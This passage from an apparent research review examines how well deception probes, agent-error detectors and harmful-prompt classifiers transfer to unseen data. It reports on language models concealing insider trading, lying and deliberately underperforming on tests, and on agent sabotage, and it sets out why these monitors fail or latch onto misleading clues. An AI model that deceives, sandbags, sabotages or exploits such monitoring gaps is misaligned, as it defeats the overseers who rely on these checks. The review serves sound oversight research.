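| Reasoning error | 0.9259 | 0.9056 | 0.020 | 54 |
| Observation misinterpretation | 0.9311 | 0.9238 | 0.007 | 52 |
| Tool misuse | 0.8754 | 0.8508 | 0.025 | 22 |
| Stale memory | 0.8921 | 0.8742 | 0.018 | 10 |
| Reasoning and observation | 0.9285 | 0.9001 | 0.028 | 106 |
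| Reasoning and tool misuse | 0.9113 | 0.8841 | 0.027 | 76 |
| Reasoning and stale memory | 0.9206 | 0.9025 | 0.018 | 64 |
| Observation and tool misuse | 0.9145 | 0.8860 | 0.028 | 74 |
| Observation and stale memory | 0.9248 | 0.9132 | 0.012 | 62 |
| Tool misuse and stale memory | 0.8806 | 0.8484 | 0.032 | 32 |

AUROC fell by at most 0.025 when one error type was left out and by at most 0.032 when two were. Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction uses attention patterns common to all the error types, not the content of particular errors.

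That may be right, but the table lacks an untransformed reference, which here would be a correction trained only on clean records. Training on the other three types would have provided 84% of the available gain on reasoning errors if that correction had an AUROC of 0.80, but only 22% if it had an AUROC of 0.90. The small drops from leaving a type out therefore don't show that training on the other types helped much.

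Two of the test sets are also very small. The stale memory set has only 10 incorrect steps, so each one accounts for a tenth of the comparisons used to compute AUROC. If one moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.1, more than five times the reported drop. For tool misuse, which has 22 incorrect steps, the same change would lower AUROC by 0.045. Testing both versions of PAIR on the same steps helps, but the true drops for these two sets could still easily be larger or smaller than reported.

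The left-out type may also have appeared in training. According to the main text, the hidden-state probe was trained only on clean records, but according to an appendix, it was trained on clean and contaminated records together. If the appendix is right, and Kim and colleagues reused that probe in this test, part of PAIR had already been trained on the supposedly new type.

PAIR worked as a reward. Agents trained with it completed 24.9% of tasks in one collection and 45.0% in another, compared with 18.5% and 38.8% for agents rewarded only for the final result. Agents rewarded by an external language model completed 23.9% and 42.0%. PAIR's one-point lead over that method in the first collection is much smaller than the roughly four-point spread between training runs.

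### Deception in new situations

Some of the losses are much larger when probes are used to detect deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave the model Gemma 2 9B simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states to tell the two instructions apart, then tested it on ten datasets of the model's own replies, in situations such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test.

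The average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The best single pair of training instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results.

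In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B, using role-play data, and tested it on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.874 when the model was questioned about an insider trade, 0.706 when it reported on the trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on the test datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the model's hidden states did contain evidence of deception.

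They then restricted the role-play probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the hidden states, chosen using labelled examples from the test dataset. This raised AUROC to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance, even though the probe still learned its weights only from role-play. The original probe had therefore relied on features specific to role-play when more general ones were available. The general features were harder to find without test examples. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they represented, AUROC rose to 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on underperformance.

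The loss can be much smaller. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on instructed lies. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The 0.918 is the best result across choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe, so it may be slightly too high.

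Success also depended on what the classifier had to distinguish. Luikham trained another classifier to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. After training on instructed lies, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. After training on spontaneous lies, it correctly classified 92.5% of fabrications, 77% of omissions and 94.5% of honest replies.

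### Harmful prompts from new sources

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, which held about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts in total. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.996. When each dataset in turn was left out of training, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two AUROC scores ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

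Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points across the six datasets with their own test sets. The classifier flagged 91% of the prompts in one left-out collection of harmful requests but only 43% in another. On a dataset of attacks on tool-using agents, the version that used Llama's hidden states detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the version for the smallest Qwen model detected none.

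One possible reason is that classifiers learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the same hidden states with 89% accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to removing the gap.

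### How different were the families?

The table compares the loss in AUROC on left-out families with performance after training on them.

| Study | Left out | Loss in AUROC | Origin of the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One or two types of agent error | 0.007–0.032 | One model rewrote all the records |
| Luikham | Instructed or spontaneous lies | 0.001–0.063 | One model wrote both sets of scenarios |
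| Fomin | One dataset of prompts | 0.080–0.165 | Mostly separate sources |
| Yoo and Skapars | Three deception datasets | About 0.07–0.26 | Different scenarios |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten deception datasets | About 0.3 on average | Simple facts in training, realistic situations in tests |

The two studies with the smallest losses each used one model to create all their families. PAIR used GPT-4o-mini to write every error and left everything after the rewritten step unchanged. A corrupted tool call could therefore be followed by the output of the original, correct call. All four types could share this mismatch, which a real mistake wouldn't produce, and the correction could learn to use it. Three of the types also overlap in meaning, since misreading an output and relying on outdated information are both forms of bad reasoning. Tool misuse is the most distinct type, and leaving it out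 caused the largest single drop, but this is weak evidence because there were only 22 incorrect steps.

The large losses are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Natarajan and colleagues changed the topic, format and length of the text along with the kind of deception, so any of these could have caused the losses. The probes trained on the test datasets may also have used clues specific to those datasets, as Fomin's classifiers probably did. An AUROC of 0.993 would then overstate how well these probes detect deception, and the gap would overstate how much of that ability failed to transfer.

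Fomin's families came from different sources but did not necessarily contain different kinds of attack. When one collection of harmful requests was left out, others stayed in training. A change of source can therefore matter a great deal even when the kind of request is familiar. Datasets built by similar methods could also make the gap look too small. Fomin merged two that used identical system prompts, which prevented a model from training on one and being tested on the other.

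Probes don't always perform much worse when their training and test data come from different sources. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehood. The probes detected sabotage by agents with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

Families with different names and sources can still share a misleading clue. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three test sets to check eight existing probes for this problem. In the first, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and only the false answer followed this instruction. In the second, the false answer was made more likely in context, and in the third, it matched the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Every probe failed at least one test. If a probe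 detects disobedience instead of falsehood, it will seem to transfer to any new family in which lying also means disobeying.

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that few of the families of text changes left out of training may be truly new. Of its 84 left-out families, six were exact duplicates of others in the pool, and 54 were new examples of kinds already used in training. The remaining 24 covered 18 kinds with no mechanical overlap with training, such as changes of units or dates. Reporting results separately for these 24 would show whether a good average comes mainly from familiar kinds of change.
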